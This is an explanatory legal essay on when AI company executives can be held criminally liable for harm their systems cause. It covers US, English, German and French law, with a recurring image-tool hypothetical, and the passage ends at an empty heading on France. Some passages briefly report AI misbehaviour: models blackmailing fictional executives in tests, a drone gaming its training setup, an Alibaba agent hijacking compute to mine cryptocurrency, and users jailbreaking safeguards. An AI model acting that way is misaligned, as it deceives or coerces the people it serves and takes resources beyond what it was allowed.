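# Personal criminal liability of technology executives for harms caused by their AI systems

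## Crimes, companies and the people who run them

Personal criminal liability means that an individual, as distinct from a company, can be convicted and punished. Technology executives are the chief executives, directors and senior managers who run a technology company or a large part of it. They now also risk criminal liability for the text and images that AI systems produce and the actions those systems take on other computers.

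In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people. Uthmeier said chat logs showed that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had consulted ChatGPT on what gun to use, which ammunition went with it and when he would find more people on campus (Michigan Public, 2026, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*). OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and denied any responsibility, according to Fortune (2026). The state's subpoena demanded safety policies, along with organisation charts listing OpenAI's executives, directors, department heads and senior managers on three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal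 Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Requesting the charts falls far short of charging anyone listed on them, but a prosecutor would begin that way to find out who made which decisions.

A prosecutor in that position can pursue the user, the company, the engineers or the executives. The user is usually the easiest to convict, because the user typed the request and wanted the result. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year sentence for James Strahler, whose crimes included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence to numerous victims. The company has the records. Delaware's justice department served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Engineers built the system,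 and executives decided to release it. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's Office named OpenAI's chief executive alongside the company in an inquiry into a data breach (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Such inquiries can be civil or criminal, and opening one is well short of bringing a charge.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that an AI system cannot be sued or prosecuted because it has no legal personality. Unless a person or company is liable for the harm it causes, there is a "liability gap".

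A person can also be involved in a harm without being punishable for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate four senses of "responsible": causing an event, having a role that carries duties, being liable to a legal sanction, and being morally answerable. A chief executive nearly always has a role with duties and will often count as one cause among many, but criminal liability requires more than either.

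### The elements of an offence

Suppose a company's image tool makes sexual pictures of real people on request, and that users who make them commit an offence. On day 1, nobody at the company knows the tool does this. On day 10, the safety team tells the chief executive and offers a fix that would cut usage by 5%. On day 20, the chief executive refuses the fix. The tool works the same way throughout, but the chief executive's state of mind changes, and liability for most criminal offences depends on state of mind.

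Most offences require both forbidden conduct and a particular state of mind, called the mental element. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many American states have partly adopted, ranks four such states of mind.

- **Intention**, which the Code calls purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object.
- **Knowledge**: the person is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not it is welcome. Where the offence turns on a fact and not a result (that the woman in the picture is real, say), awareness of the fact is enough.
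- **Recklessness**: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in that situation.
- **Negligence**: the person is unaware of such a risk but should have seen it, and missing it was a gross deviation from reasonable care.

Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of knowledge is enough for an offence that requires recklessness. When a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a legislature that wants to punish negligence must say so. Ignorance of the law is generally no defence. The chief executive must know about the pictures but need not know that they are illegal.

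On day 1, then, the chief executive is negligent at most, and only if any competent person launching an image tool would have foreseen this. The refusal on day 20 looks reckless at the least. The fix would reduce usage by only 5%, and the smaller the burden of a precaution, the harder it is to justify the risk of not taking it. The refusal probably also meets the test for knowledge, since more pictures are practically certain to follow. Intention is harder to prove, because the chief executive wants the traffic and might be just as happy if users made harmless pictures. But if the lost 5% would consist mostly of people who come to the tool for sexual pictures, a prosecutor could fairly argue that the company wanted those pictures made. Intention is easier to prove in English law, which allows a jury to find it where the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain.

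Many courts treat wilful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one suspects, as knowledge. The *Model Penal Code* similarly treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes it does not exist. A chief executive who hears rumours of harm and cancels the safety team's briefing to avoid confirming them gains little protection under either rule.

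The knowledge must belong to a human being, and AI can make this requirement hard to meet. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system sends all its messages to investors, with no employee reading them first, and learns that false statements sell more. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly, but the company's staff know only that messages are going out, and may have thought falsehoods very unlikely. Perhaps nobody is guilty. The Commission calls such liability gaps a central concern as AI systems become more autonomous. It also notes that the law already leaves some harm done by people unpunished, and does not decide whether a gap here would be acceptable or would require reform. Companies will not be able to claim indefinitely that nobody expected falsehoods. The Commission's paper describes tests in which leading models blackmailed fictional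 executives, and a director who has read such results will struggle to say that deception by an AI system was unforeseeable.

Strict liability removes the problem by requiring no mental element for at least one part of the offence. If supplying a tool that makes such pictures were a strict liability offence, the supplier would be guilty from the first day. The *Model Penal Code* allows strict liability, which it calls absolute liability, only for minor "violations" and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

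The refusal on day 20 raises a separate difficulty because it is a failure to act. Under the Code, an omission on its own is criminal only if the offence expressly covers omissions or some other law imposes a duty to act. Whether a chief executive has a personal duty to install a safety fix depends on the country and the statute. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid the question by charging an act, in this case continuing to offer the tool after day 10.

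Complicity is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging another person's offence. Florida defines it broadly, treating anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, just like the person who carries it out, as FOX 13 News explained in its report on the OpenAI investigation. Uthmeier said in that report that if the chatbot were a person, the charge would be first-degree murder. This comparison leaves out the hardest part of the case, because a human adviser would have had their own state of mind, whereas the prosecutor of an AI company has to find the guilty mind among its staff.

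Legal systems differ on the mental state they require of an accomplice. The *Model Penal Code* generally requires the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence, so the chief executive who only wanted traffic may well escape liability. In other systems, knowingly helping is enough, and day 20 puts the chief executive at far greater risk of liability.

### Punishment, damages and fines

The same refusal could lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit and a regulator's fine, and the differences between them matter to the executive in charge.

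| | Criminal case | Civil claim | Regulator's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | A prosecutor | The injured person, or a public authority | The regulator, often subject to appeal in court |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Balance of probabilities: more likely than not | Depends on the statute, usually below the criminal standard |
| Consequence | Prison, a fine, a criminal record | Compensation, or a court order to do or stop something | Money, usually from the company |
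| Insurance | Often pays for lawyers, never serves the sentence | Commonly pays damages | Depends on the country and the policy |

The standards of proof are those of English and American law. Florida is using both criminal and civil law. Alongside the criminal investigation, Attorney General Uthmeier sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reported a further filing in September. A state can win a civil case like this on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction.

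A financial penalty has little effect on an executive if someone else pays it. Directors' and officers' insurance typically covers an executive's legal costs until a court makes a final finding of deliberate wrongdoing. A company may also indemnify its executives, which means paying their legal costs or penalties itself. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a company to reimburse even a criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. Britain's Companies Act 2006 is stricter and bars a company from covering a director's criminal fine or the costs of defending a case that ends in the director's conviction. Much of the case for criminal liability rests on the fact that nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence.

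Tsetis (2026), an investor in the AI companies Anthropic and xAI, makes this case in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. Tsetis argues that corporate penalties are often such a small fraction of turnover that companies treat them as "just another line item". Tsetis would hold executives accountable if they knowingly release dangerous systems, deprive their safety teams of resources or ignore them, or hide problems. These correspond to knowledge and recklessness on the ladder above, so the proposal would not make the chief executive liable on day 1. Tsetis takes no position on whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

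### How a company commits a crime

A company has no mind, so the law attributes a person's state of mind to it. Under the broad rule in American federal courts, a company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. French law holds a company liable for crimes committed on its behalf by its governing organs or representatives.

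Companies used to be hardest to convict under English law. A company was guilty only if an individual who represented its "directing mind and will" committed the offence, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains, and in a large company almost nobody below the board qualified. Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes from December 2023, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has now extended the relaxed test to every offence. From 29 June 2026, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too, according to the law firm Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures, as Hargreaves (2026) stresses in *Section 250*. If the chief executive's refusal on day 20 is an offence in Britain, the company is therefore guilty as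 well, and the safety team's careful work on day 10 is no defence.

Section 250 attributes a manager's guilt to the company, but it does not make executives guilty of the company's offences. The prosecution must still prove an executive's own conduct and state of mind, and a company can easily be guilty when its executives are not. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) places the section at the end of a series of reforms that made companies easier to convict. Under one of the earlier reforms, the offence of failing to prevent bribery, a company can be guilty because an agent paid a bribe that the board never heard of. The corporate manslaughter law of 2007 goes further and rules out convicting any individual of aiding the company's offence.

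Legislatures that want to hold individuals liable therefore have to write a rule that does so. The usual British rule makes an officer guilty of the company's offence if the officer agreed to it (consent), tolerated it (connivance) or carelessly allowed it (neglect).

### Four routes to the chief executive

A prosecutor can treat the chief executive as an accomplice in the users' offences. A regulator can order the company to fix the tool, with criminal penalties for individuals who disobey. A legislature can make it a crime to build or supply a certain kind of system, whatever users do with it. Some laws also punish people in responsible positions who could have prevented the company's offence but did not.

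So far, the people convicted have been small developers. A federal judge in Manhattan sentenced the Ukrainian developer who ran OnlyFake, an AI-driven website for faking identity documents, to time served after a year in jail (Law360, *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*). A court in Shanghai convicted the developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, over its sexual conversations with users. As of 5 December 2026, no head of a major AI company is known to have been convicted over an AI output.

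Tsetis concludes that nothing in law yet holds the people who run companies personally accountable. This is right about outcomes so far but overstates the gap in the law, because the ordinary rules on complicity apply to chief executives as they do to anyone else. Prosecutors in Paris are trying to use those rules against Elon Musk. In May 2026 they asked judges to place him under formal investigation in a case that covers X and its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The head of their cybercrime section was still pressing for this in late August, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

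## Tracing an AI system's output to one executive's fault

To convict a chief executive over an AI system's output, a prosecutor must link the executive to a picture or message that the executive probably never saw. The executive must have done something the law forbids or failed to do something it requires, and that conduct must have caused the harm or assisted whoever caused it. The executive must also have had the state of mind the offence requires. In a company of thousands, the prosecutor has to show that the relevant knowledge reached the executive.

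### Conduct: releasing a system or leaving it running

Approving a release is the easiest conduct to prove, because it is a positive act with a date and usually a signature. But executives often approve a release before anyone knows it is defective, and learn of the defect once the system is running. If they then do nothing, the accusation is that they failed to act, so the prosecutor usually has to show that they had a duty to do so.

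German law imposes such a duty on the makers of dangerous products. In the leading case, reports that a leather spray had injured customers reached its manufacturer in late autumn 1980, according to the timeline from Kirsch (2010), in *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht*. The company changed the recipe and briefly halted production and sales in April 1981. At a special meeting on 12 May, its managing directors decided against a recall, and more customers fell ill. In the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, held that anyone who markets a product whose normal use endangers health must avert the harm. It largely upheld the directors' convictions.

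The criminal lawyers Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, apply this line of cases to self-driving cars and other learning machines. A producer must test the machine before selling it, monitor complaints afterwards, and respond to reports of harm at once by issuing a warning, recalling the machine or halting sales. A producer who fails to do so may be guilty of injuring people even though selling the machine was legal.

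American and English law are less demanding. More than thirty American states recognise some duty after a sale, such as a duty to warn, but Gless and colleagues found that courts had repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update what they had sold, and a safety fix for an AI system is an update. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that English common law is reluctant to punish omissions. The main precedent for punishing someone who merely failed to stop another person's crime is a 1907 case about a car owner who sat beside a speeding driver and did not intervene. Krook objects that an AI developer, unlike the car owner, is not present when a user types a prompt.

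That objection is weak for a service that runs on the company's own servers, because every request passes through them and the chief executive can order a change at any time. The objection is much stronger for a model that the company has published for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

Felix Somm, who ran the German subsidiary of the American online service CompuServe, was one of the first internet executives to be prosecuted. In May 1998 the Munich Local Court gave him a two-year suspended sentence, even though the prosecutors by then wanted an acquittal. It held him jointly responsible with the parent company for child pornography and other illegal material in discussion groups that German customers could reach. The regional court acquitted him in November 1999 because the material was on the parent's servers in the United States and he had no power to remove it.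 He had given the parent the police's list of groups and asked it to block them. The head of an AI company's national sales office is in much the same position as Somm, unlike a chief executive who can install a fix and refuses.

### Causation: users, other developers and the model

Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the result. Approving a release easily passes this test, because a working image tool and a user's request are together enough to produce a picture, and without the release there would be no tool. But the work of dozens of engineers passes too, so criminal courts also consider whether a later event made the harm somebody else's doing.

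German and American lawyers accept that another person's free act can break the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and a harm. Gless and colleagues give the example of a driver who injures someone and is probably not liable for the victim's death if the victim then dies in a hospital fire set by an arsonist. The limits are unclear, and someone who carelessly leaves a loaded gun in a public place may still be liable for what a stranger does with it. An AI company would argue that a user who jailbreaks its model, meaning tricks it into ignoring its safeguards, breaks the chain as the arsonist does. Krook would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a company could install weak safeguards and then blame anyone who got past them.

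Users need no jailbreak to get illegal pictures from a tool that makes them on request, but they still choose to make them. That choice could leave a gap in the case against the executive, so a prosecutor will often prefer to charge complicity, which treats the user's act as the offence that the executive assisted.

Changes made by other developers can also make it harder to trace a harm to an executive. Many companies fine-tune models they did not build, which means training them further on new examples, and this can remove safeguards. In a rough parallel, American product liability law requires the injured person to show that nobody substantially altered the product after it went on sale, as Krook notes. An executive whose company published a safe model has a good argument if a stranger made it unsafe, but a weaker one if the company's own tests had shown that a few hours of fine-tuning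 would make it unsafe.

The model's unpredictability is a weaker defence than it first appears. Learning systems do surprise their makers. *Forms of Robot Liability* describes a drone that engineers trained to stay inside a circle by switching it off whenever it strayed and carrying it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge, because it would then be carried back inside. But Gless and colleagues argue that unpredictability calls for care and does not excuse harm, just as a zoo manager who releases a tiger cannot plead that tigers are wild animals. They also reject the idea that the machine's behaviour breaks the chain of causation, partly because an apparent quirk may be the result of bad programming, and partly because nobody would then be liable.

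A prosecutor also does not have to explain what happened inside the model. Scientists never established which substance in the leather spray made people ill, but the Bundesgerichtshof held that excluding the other possible causes was enough to prove causation. The same reasoning should apply to a neural network that nobody can fully interpret.

Omissions add another difficulty because the prosecutor must prove that acting would have prevented the harm. Suppose an executive refused a fix that would have stopped 90% of illegal pictures. Of 1,000 illegal pictures made after the refusal, about 900 would not exist if the executive had accepted the fix. But for any one picture, there is a 10% chance that the fix would have missed it, which may be enough for reasonable doubt. If the company kept its records, an expert can run the same request through the repaired tool and see what it produces, an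 advantage prosecutors lacked in the leather spray case.

### The mental element: knowing the rate but not the victim

Suppose an image service handles 10 million requests a day and produces an illegal picture once in every 100,000, or an average of 100 a day. If the failures are independent, the daily count will almost always be between 70 and 130, and the chance of a day with none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Yet any single request is 99.999% likely to be harmless. An executive who has read these figures knows that the service will produce illegal pictures tomorrow, but not who will receive them or whom they will show.

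Under the *Model Penal Code*, an executive knowingly causes a result only if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. Whether they are depends on how the offence describes the result. An executive whose service makes illegal pictures has that certainty if the crime is running such a service, but foresaw only a minute chance of the result if the charge concerns one picture of one named woman.

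Not knowing the victim's name cannot by itself be a defence. Someone who plants a bomb in a crowded station does not know who will die, and no court would accept that as an excuse. But treating every statistical certainty as knowledge has odd results. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that some workers will die, however careful it is, and nobody thinks its directors knowingly kill. The rule would also penalise executives of larger companies. A small rival running the same model on 1,000 requests a day would expect one illegal picture every 100 days, and on any given day its chief executive could truthfully say there would probably be none. If the larger company halved its failure rate, its executives would still know about the remaining 50 pictures a day.

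Recklessness fits these cases better, because it requires the risk to be unjustifiable as well as known. A court can then compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. Under one common formula, usually applied to negligence, a defendant is at fault for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. If a system receives 10 million requests a day and fails once in every 100,000, the expected daily harm is 100 times the harm of one picture, so the company should take any precaution that costs less than that. Krook dislikes such calculations because companies will claim enormous benefits for AI while insisting that its harms are impossible to predict.

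The average failure rate can also be misleading. Of those 10 million requests, perhaps only 200 are for a sexual picture of a real person, and 100 of them succeed. The failure rate is 1 in 100,000 across all requests but one in two among those 200. If a company can identify the dangerous requests in advance and its executive does nothing about them, the case for knowledge is much stronger. It remains weak if failures occur at random and nobody can predict which requests will cause them.

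Intention is easier to establish under German law, where it includes foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. The court convicted the leather spray directors of intentional injury even though they could not have known which customers would fall ill after their meeting.

### What society accepts, and what an executive avoids learning

Some failures remain after every reasonable precaution, and Gless and colleagues would not punish anyone for them. They note that 3,377 people died on German roads in 2014, mostly through human error. If self-driving cars would reduce that number, they argue, society has reason to tolerate the rare deaths the cars cause, and a producer who has used the best available knowledge to build, test and monitor the cars should not be guilty of negligence. The person harmed is the victim of a socially accepted risk. Gless and colleagues would be stricter with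 machines of less social value, such as toys.

It is hard to decide when society has accepted a risk. Self-driving cars at least offer safer roads to the people they endanger, but a woman whose face appears in a sexual picture gets nothing from the tool that made it and may never have heard of the tool. Even as proposed, the exemption would not protect an executive who ignores a report of harm, because it requires executives to react to such reports.

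An executive may deliberately avoid learning about a system's problems. The usual American test for such wilful blindness comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which the Supreme Court borrowed from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A general belief that all AI systems sometimes go wrong is not enough for the first part. An executive who sees alarming results from a small trial and cancels the full test probably meets both. Wilful blindness is harder to prove against an executive who never orders any tests, which gives executives an incentive not to test.

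In English law, an accomplice must know the essential matters that make up the other person's offence, according to a 1950 judgment that Krook quotes. The House of Lords later relaxed this a little when it upheld the conviction of a man who guided attackers to a pub. He knew that an attack was coming that night, but not whether the attackers meant to bomb the pub or shoot people. A chief executive knows only that some users out of millions will commit an offence, and English courts have not yet decided whether that is enough for complicity.

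An Italian case suggests that executives may not be criminally liable for content on their company's service that they did not know about. In September 2006, students in Turin posted a clip on Google Video of themselves bullying a disabled classmate. It stayed up for about two months, until the police asked Google to remove it. In February 2010 a Milan court gave three Google executives six-month suspended sentences for unlawful processing of personal data, although none of them had taken part in posting or reviewing the clip. The Milan appeal court acquitted them in December 2012, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals a year later. The courts held that the people who upload a video are responsible for the personal data in it, and that a host has no general duty to screen uploads. They also held that the executives lacked the intention the offence required because they did not know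 about the clip.

Anyone who runs a large video site knows that some uploads will invade somebody's privacy, so the Italian courts evidently required more than this general knowledge. The executives of an AI company could rely on that part of the decision. The part about hosting helps them less, because students filmed the clip in Turin, whereas an image tool makes the picture itself.

### Knowledge spread across a company

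In a large AI company, a tester may know the failure rate, an engineer may know that a fix exists, a lawyer may know that the pictures are illegal, and the chief executive may know only that usage is growing. Porter and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence a system that it is extremely hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. Some American courts have convicted a company by adding together what different employees knew, but an individual, such as the chief executive, can be guilty only on the basis of what that person knew or deliberately avoided knowing.

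Blame may then fall on the person closest to the accident. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US safety investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver. Bo recounts in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that prosecutors charged the driver. They had already decided that the evidence did not support charging Uber.

Internal documents help a prosecutor more than any legal theory. Companies now test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, which is called red-teaming, and Krook expects prosecutors to use the results to prove that developers knew their systems could commit particular crimes. The results implicate an executive only if the executive saw them, so a prosecutor will want the briefing slides, the attendance list and the executive's reply.

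Directors who make a decision together can each be held criminally responsible for it. In the leather spray case, each director could have argued that a single vote for a recall would have changed nothing, but the Bundesgerichtshof rejected this argument and held all those who had agreed to do nothing jointly responsible. A director who voted for the fix and was outvoted would have a far better defence. Wörner explains in *Täterschaft und Teilnahme vor den Herausforderungen von Gremienentscheidungen und Organisationsverschulden* that collective decisions are still hard to fit into German criminal law, which recognises only individual guilt.

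### The image tool on days 1, 10 and 20

Apply these steps to the company whose tool makes sexual pictures of real people on request.

| | Day 1: nobody knows | Day 10: the safety team reports | Day 20: the chief executive refuses the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Approving the release | Keeping the tool online | Keeping it online and rejecting a repair |
| Causation | The release is one cause, but users make the requests | The same | The same, and tests can show which pictures the fix would have stopped |
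| Mental element | Negligence at most | Knowledge of what the tool does, with little time yet to respond | Recklessness, and probably knowledge |
| Whose knowledge | Nobody's | The safety team's and the chief executive's | The chief executive's |

The days between the report and the refusal are the hardest to judge. A chief executive may reasonably take a day or two to check that a fix works, but the tool keeps making pictures in the meantime. The German standard requires an immediate reaction to reports of harm, so liability could begin well before day 20 unless the company switched off the feature while it considered the repair. An English or American prosecutor would be safer charging only what happened after the refusal.

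By day 20, it matters little that the chief executive's knowledge is statistical, because the executive knows that the tool makes these pictures whenever someone asks, not as a rare fault. Causation and complicity are still arguable, because the decision leads to pictures only when users choose to request them.

### When no individual is at fault

Some harms will fail all of these tests. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises three ways of assigning criminal liability for them, proposed by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy.

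Under Hallevy's first model, the AI system is an innocent agent, like a child whom an adult sends to deliver drugs, and the programmer or user behind it is criminally liable. The model applies only if that person intended the system to commit the offence or knew that it would. Abbott and Sarch add in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that if the system is merely a tool, a prosecutor can charge the person directly without the innocent-agent doctrine.

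A second model covers crimes that were a natural and probable consequence of building or using the system. In Hallevy's example, a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory classed a worker as a threat to its task and pushed him into a machine, killing him. Programmers could be liable if they should have foreseen that kind of harm. Abbott and Sarch object to calling this "natural and probable consequence" liability, because the existing doctrine with that name normally applies to people who were already helping with some other crime. When there is no other crime, Hallevy's model amounts to ordinary negligence and works only if a legislature has made negligence criminal for that harm.

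Under the third model, a court convicts the AI system itself. Hallevy considers this easiest for strict liability offences, such as speeding by a self-driving car. But it is hard to see what punishing the system would achieve. The owner would pay any fine, and Gless and colleagues argue that a machine cannot connect what happens to it with anything it did before. Krook objects that if a court punished one running copy of a chatbot, the user could open a new chat window.

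Abbott and Sarch take the idea of punishing the AI system itself more seriously than most, but they reject it. They focus on "Hard AI Crime", where a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable human is to blame. In their hypothetical case, a program that buys supplies for Harvard students learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material and causes several deaths, although its makers and users took reasonable care. Punishing the program could express condemnation and encourage developers to be more careful, and the law already punishes companies, which have no minds either. But a court would have to treat the program as a legal person, which might lead to AI systems gradually acquiring rights, and less drastic changes could bring most of the same benefits.

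They would first create new offences for people who use AI recklessly or fail to design, test and monitor it responsibly. They would also give each AI system a "Responsible Person", who would have a legal duty to supervise it and face criminal penalties for neglecting that duty. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. If a company owned the system, they think the Responsible Person should be an executive, so that the company could not appoint a junior employee to take the blame. For harms that no criminal rule covers, they suggest civil liability or a compensation fund like the American one for vaccine injuries.

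The Responsible Person would make it much clearer whom to charge, but would not close the gap that Abbott and Sarch describe. If the executive is guilty only of negligent supervision, a Hard AI Crime still goes unpunished when the executive supervised carefully. Making the executive guilty regardless would punish someone who did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch recognize this problem and have serious doubts about strict liability, partly because AI did not seem unusually dangerous to them and no prominent Hard AI Crime had yet occurred. The second reason is weaker now, since Krook describes an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that hijacked computing power during its training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. The American responsible corporate officer doctrine falls between negligence and strict liability by requiring that the officer had the power to prevent the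 offence.

Under an Australian theory called systems intentionality, a company's state of mind is inferred from its policies and procedures, so there is no need to find a guilty individual. Krook would apply the theory to AI companies, so that one releasing an agent without proper testing or safety standards would be reckless because of how it operates, whatever its managers were thinking. There is a related debate in Germany, which does not fully recognise corporate crime. *Mapping the Field* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) reports that Weigend has considered whether companies should be criminally responsible for harm caused by AI.

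The main objection to using the theory against executives is that it proves only the company's state of mind. In the case Krook relies on, Captain Cook College, an Australian training company, dropped two safeguards against enrolling unsuitable students, which increased its revenue and left many people with debts for courses they never took. In 2024 the High Court of Australia upheld findings of unconscionable conduct against the college in a civil case, and two of the judges drew on the idea that a company's systems reveal its intentions. The court also upheld a finding against Blake Wills, the college's former acting chief executive, but that finding required the regulator to prove that Wills personally knew the essential facts.

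## France: complicity in users' offences and running an unlawful platform

French prosecutors have pursued the heads of technology companies harder than most prosecutors elsewhere, relying largely on general rules of criminal law. Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022), the official text of the Penal Code, makes people criminally responsible only for their own conduct (article 121-1), so a company's guilt is not enough to convict its executives, as in the Australian college case. But a court can convict both the company and the individuals who committed or assisted the offence (article 121-2).

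### Complicity and fault

Under article 121-7, an accomplice is someone who knowingly gives help that makes an offence easier to prepare or commit, or who orders an offence or gives instructions for committing it. Under article 121-6, accomplices face the same punishment as the main offender.

French law requires an accomplice to help "knowingly" but, unlike the *Model Penal Code*, does not require them to want the offence to happen. In 2021 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, ruled on the cement company Lafarge, which investigators suspected of paying the Islamic State millions of dollars to keep a factory in Syria running. The court held that someone who is only trying to do business can still be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if they know that others are committing or about to commit them and that their own help makes this easier.

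A chief executive whose only aim is to attract traffic is therefore more exposed to criminal liability in France. The comparison with Lafarge is imperfect, however, because Lafarge allegedly paid one organisation whose crimes were notorious, while a chatbot company provides the same service to millions of people, most of whom do nothing illegal with it.

French courts seldom treat inaction alone as assistance, but they have done so when the person had both a duty and the power to intervene. Here too, prosecutors will prefer to charge executives with continuing to run the service.

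Article 121-3 requires intent for serious offences unless Parliament has provided otherwise. Where Parliament has made negligence criminal, the article limits the liability of people who caused the harm only indirectly, as executives nearly always do. They are guilty only if they broke a specific legal safety duty in a manifestly deliberate way, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of.

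This rule does not apply to sexual deepfakes, because that offence cannot be committed through negligence. It could matter if a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, since French law punishes causing death by negligence. A chief executive who had read reports of earlier deaths and left the chatbot unchanged could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death.

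### Delegation of powers

French courts have developed a defence for managers who cannot supervise everything themselves. The head of a business who took no personal part in an offence can avoid liability by proving that they had delegated the relevant duties to someone with the competence, authority and means to carry them out. Criminal responsibility then passes to that subordinate, who in a factory is typically the site's safety manager. The Cour de cassation stated the rule in general terms in a group of decisions in March 1993.

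An AI company could delegate in the same way to its head of safety, but that person would need real authority. A head of safety who needs the chief executive's permission to install a fix that would reduce usage by 5% probably lacks it. Delegation also fails as a defence when the chief executive took part in the decision. It is most useful to an executive who did not know that a subordinate had neglected a duty, but a charge of knowing complicity would be weak in that case anyway.

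### Sexual deepfakes

Parliament created a separate offence for sexual deepfakes in May 2024. Article 226-8-1 applies to anyone who shows the public or a third party a sexual montage or algorithm-generated sexual content that uses a person's image or words without their consent. According to the Ministère de la Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de droit pénal issues de la loi n° 2024-449* (2024), the maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, or three years and €75,000 if the content appears online. A sexual deepfake is illegal even if it is labelled as fake, whereas an older offence covers manipulated images only if they are neither obviously fake nor labelled as such.

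Article 226-8-1 makes it an offence to show the picture to others, but not to make it. A user who generates a sexual picture of a colleague and keeps it private does not commit this offence, although other rules apply if the picture shows a child. A bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, would extend the offence to creating and producing such content.

Until that changes, a company whose tool sends each picture only to the user who requested it can argue that it has shown the picture to nobody else. A prosecutor could reply that the user is a third party, but Article 111-4 requires courts to interpret criminal law strictly, which favours the company. The company's argument is much weaker if its chatbot posts the pictures publicly on a social network.

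### Running an unlawful platform

Article 323-3-2 dates from January 2023, and Parliament first had in mind dark-web markets for weapons and drugs (Mullenex, *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code*, 2026). The original amendment in the Assemblée nationale was meant to punish the platforms as well as the buyers and sellers.

- The defendant provides an online platform, meaning a service that stores what users post and makes it available to the public.
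- The platform either admits only people who use tools to hide their identity, or breaches certain legal duties, such as keeping particular data about users.
- The defendant knowingly lets users transfer products, content or services that are manifestly illegal to sell, offer, acquire or possess.

Pauget (2025), in *Amendement n° 880 (Rect)*, proposed adding three duties from the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms: publishing reports on moderation, letting people report illegal content, and telling the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Parliament adopted the proposal in a law on drug trafficking, *Loi n° 2025-532 du 13 juin 2025* (Journal officiel, 2025), which also raised the maximum penalty from five years in prison and €150,000 to seven years and €500,000. The maximum for an organised group is now ten years and €1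 million. The harsher penalties do not apply to earlier conduct.

Mullenex doubts that the elements are related. A platform that fails to publish its annual moderation report has breached a duty, but this has no obvious connection with the drugs that someone sells there. It is also unclear what would prove knowledge. Repeated takedown notices might, but platforms have no general duty to monitor what users post, so poor moderation alone should not be enough.

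Another argument is that the offence is unenforceable because France never notified the European Commission of the 2023 law, as EU rules require for draft technical regulations. An investigating judge has rejected it, but Mullenex gives it "a genuine prospect of success". As of March 2026, nobody had successfully prosecuted a platform under the article.

The article applies poorly to most AI products. A chatbot that answers each user privately is not an online platform, because it makes nothing available to the public. A social network with a built-in chatbot clearly is one, but the prosecutor must still show a transfer of something manifestly illegal. This is straightforward for sexual images of children, because possession alone is a crime, but less so for deepfakes of adults.

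### The image tool in France

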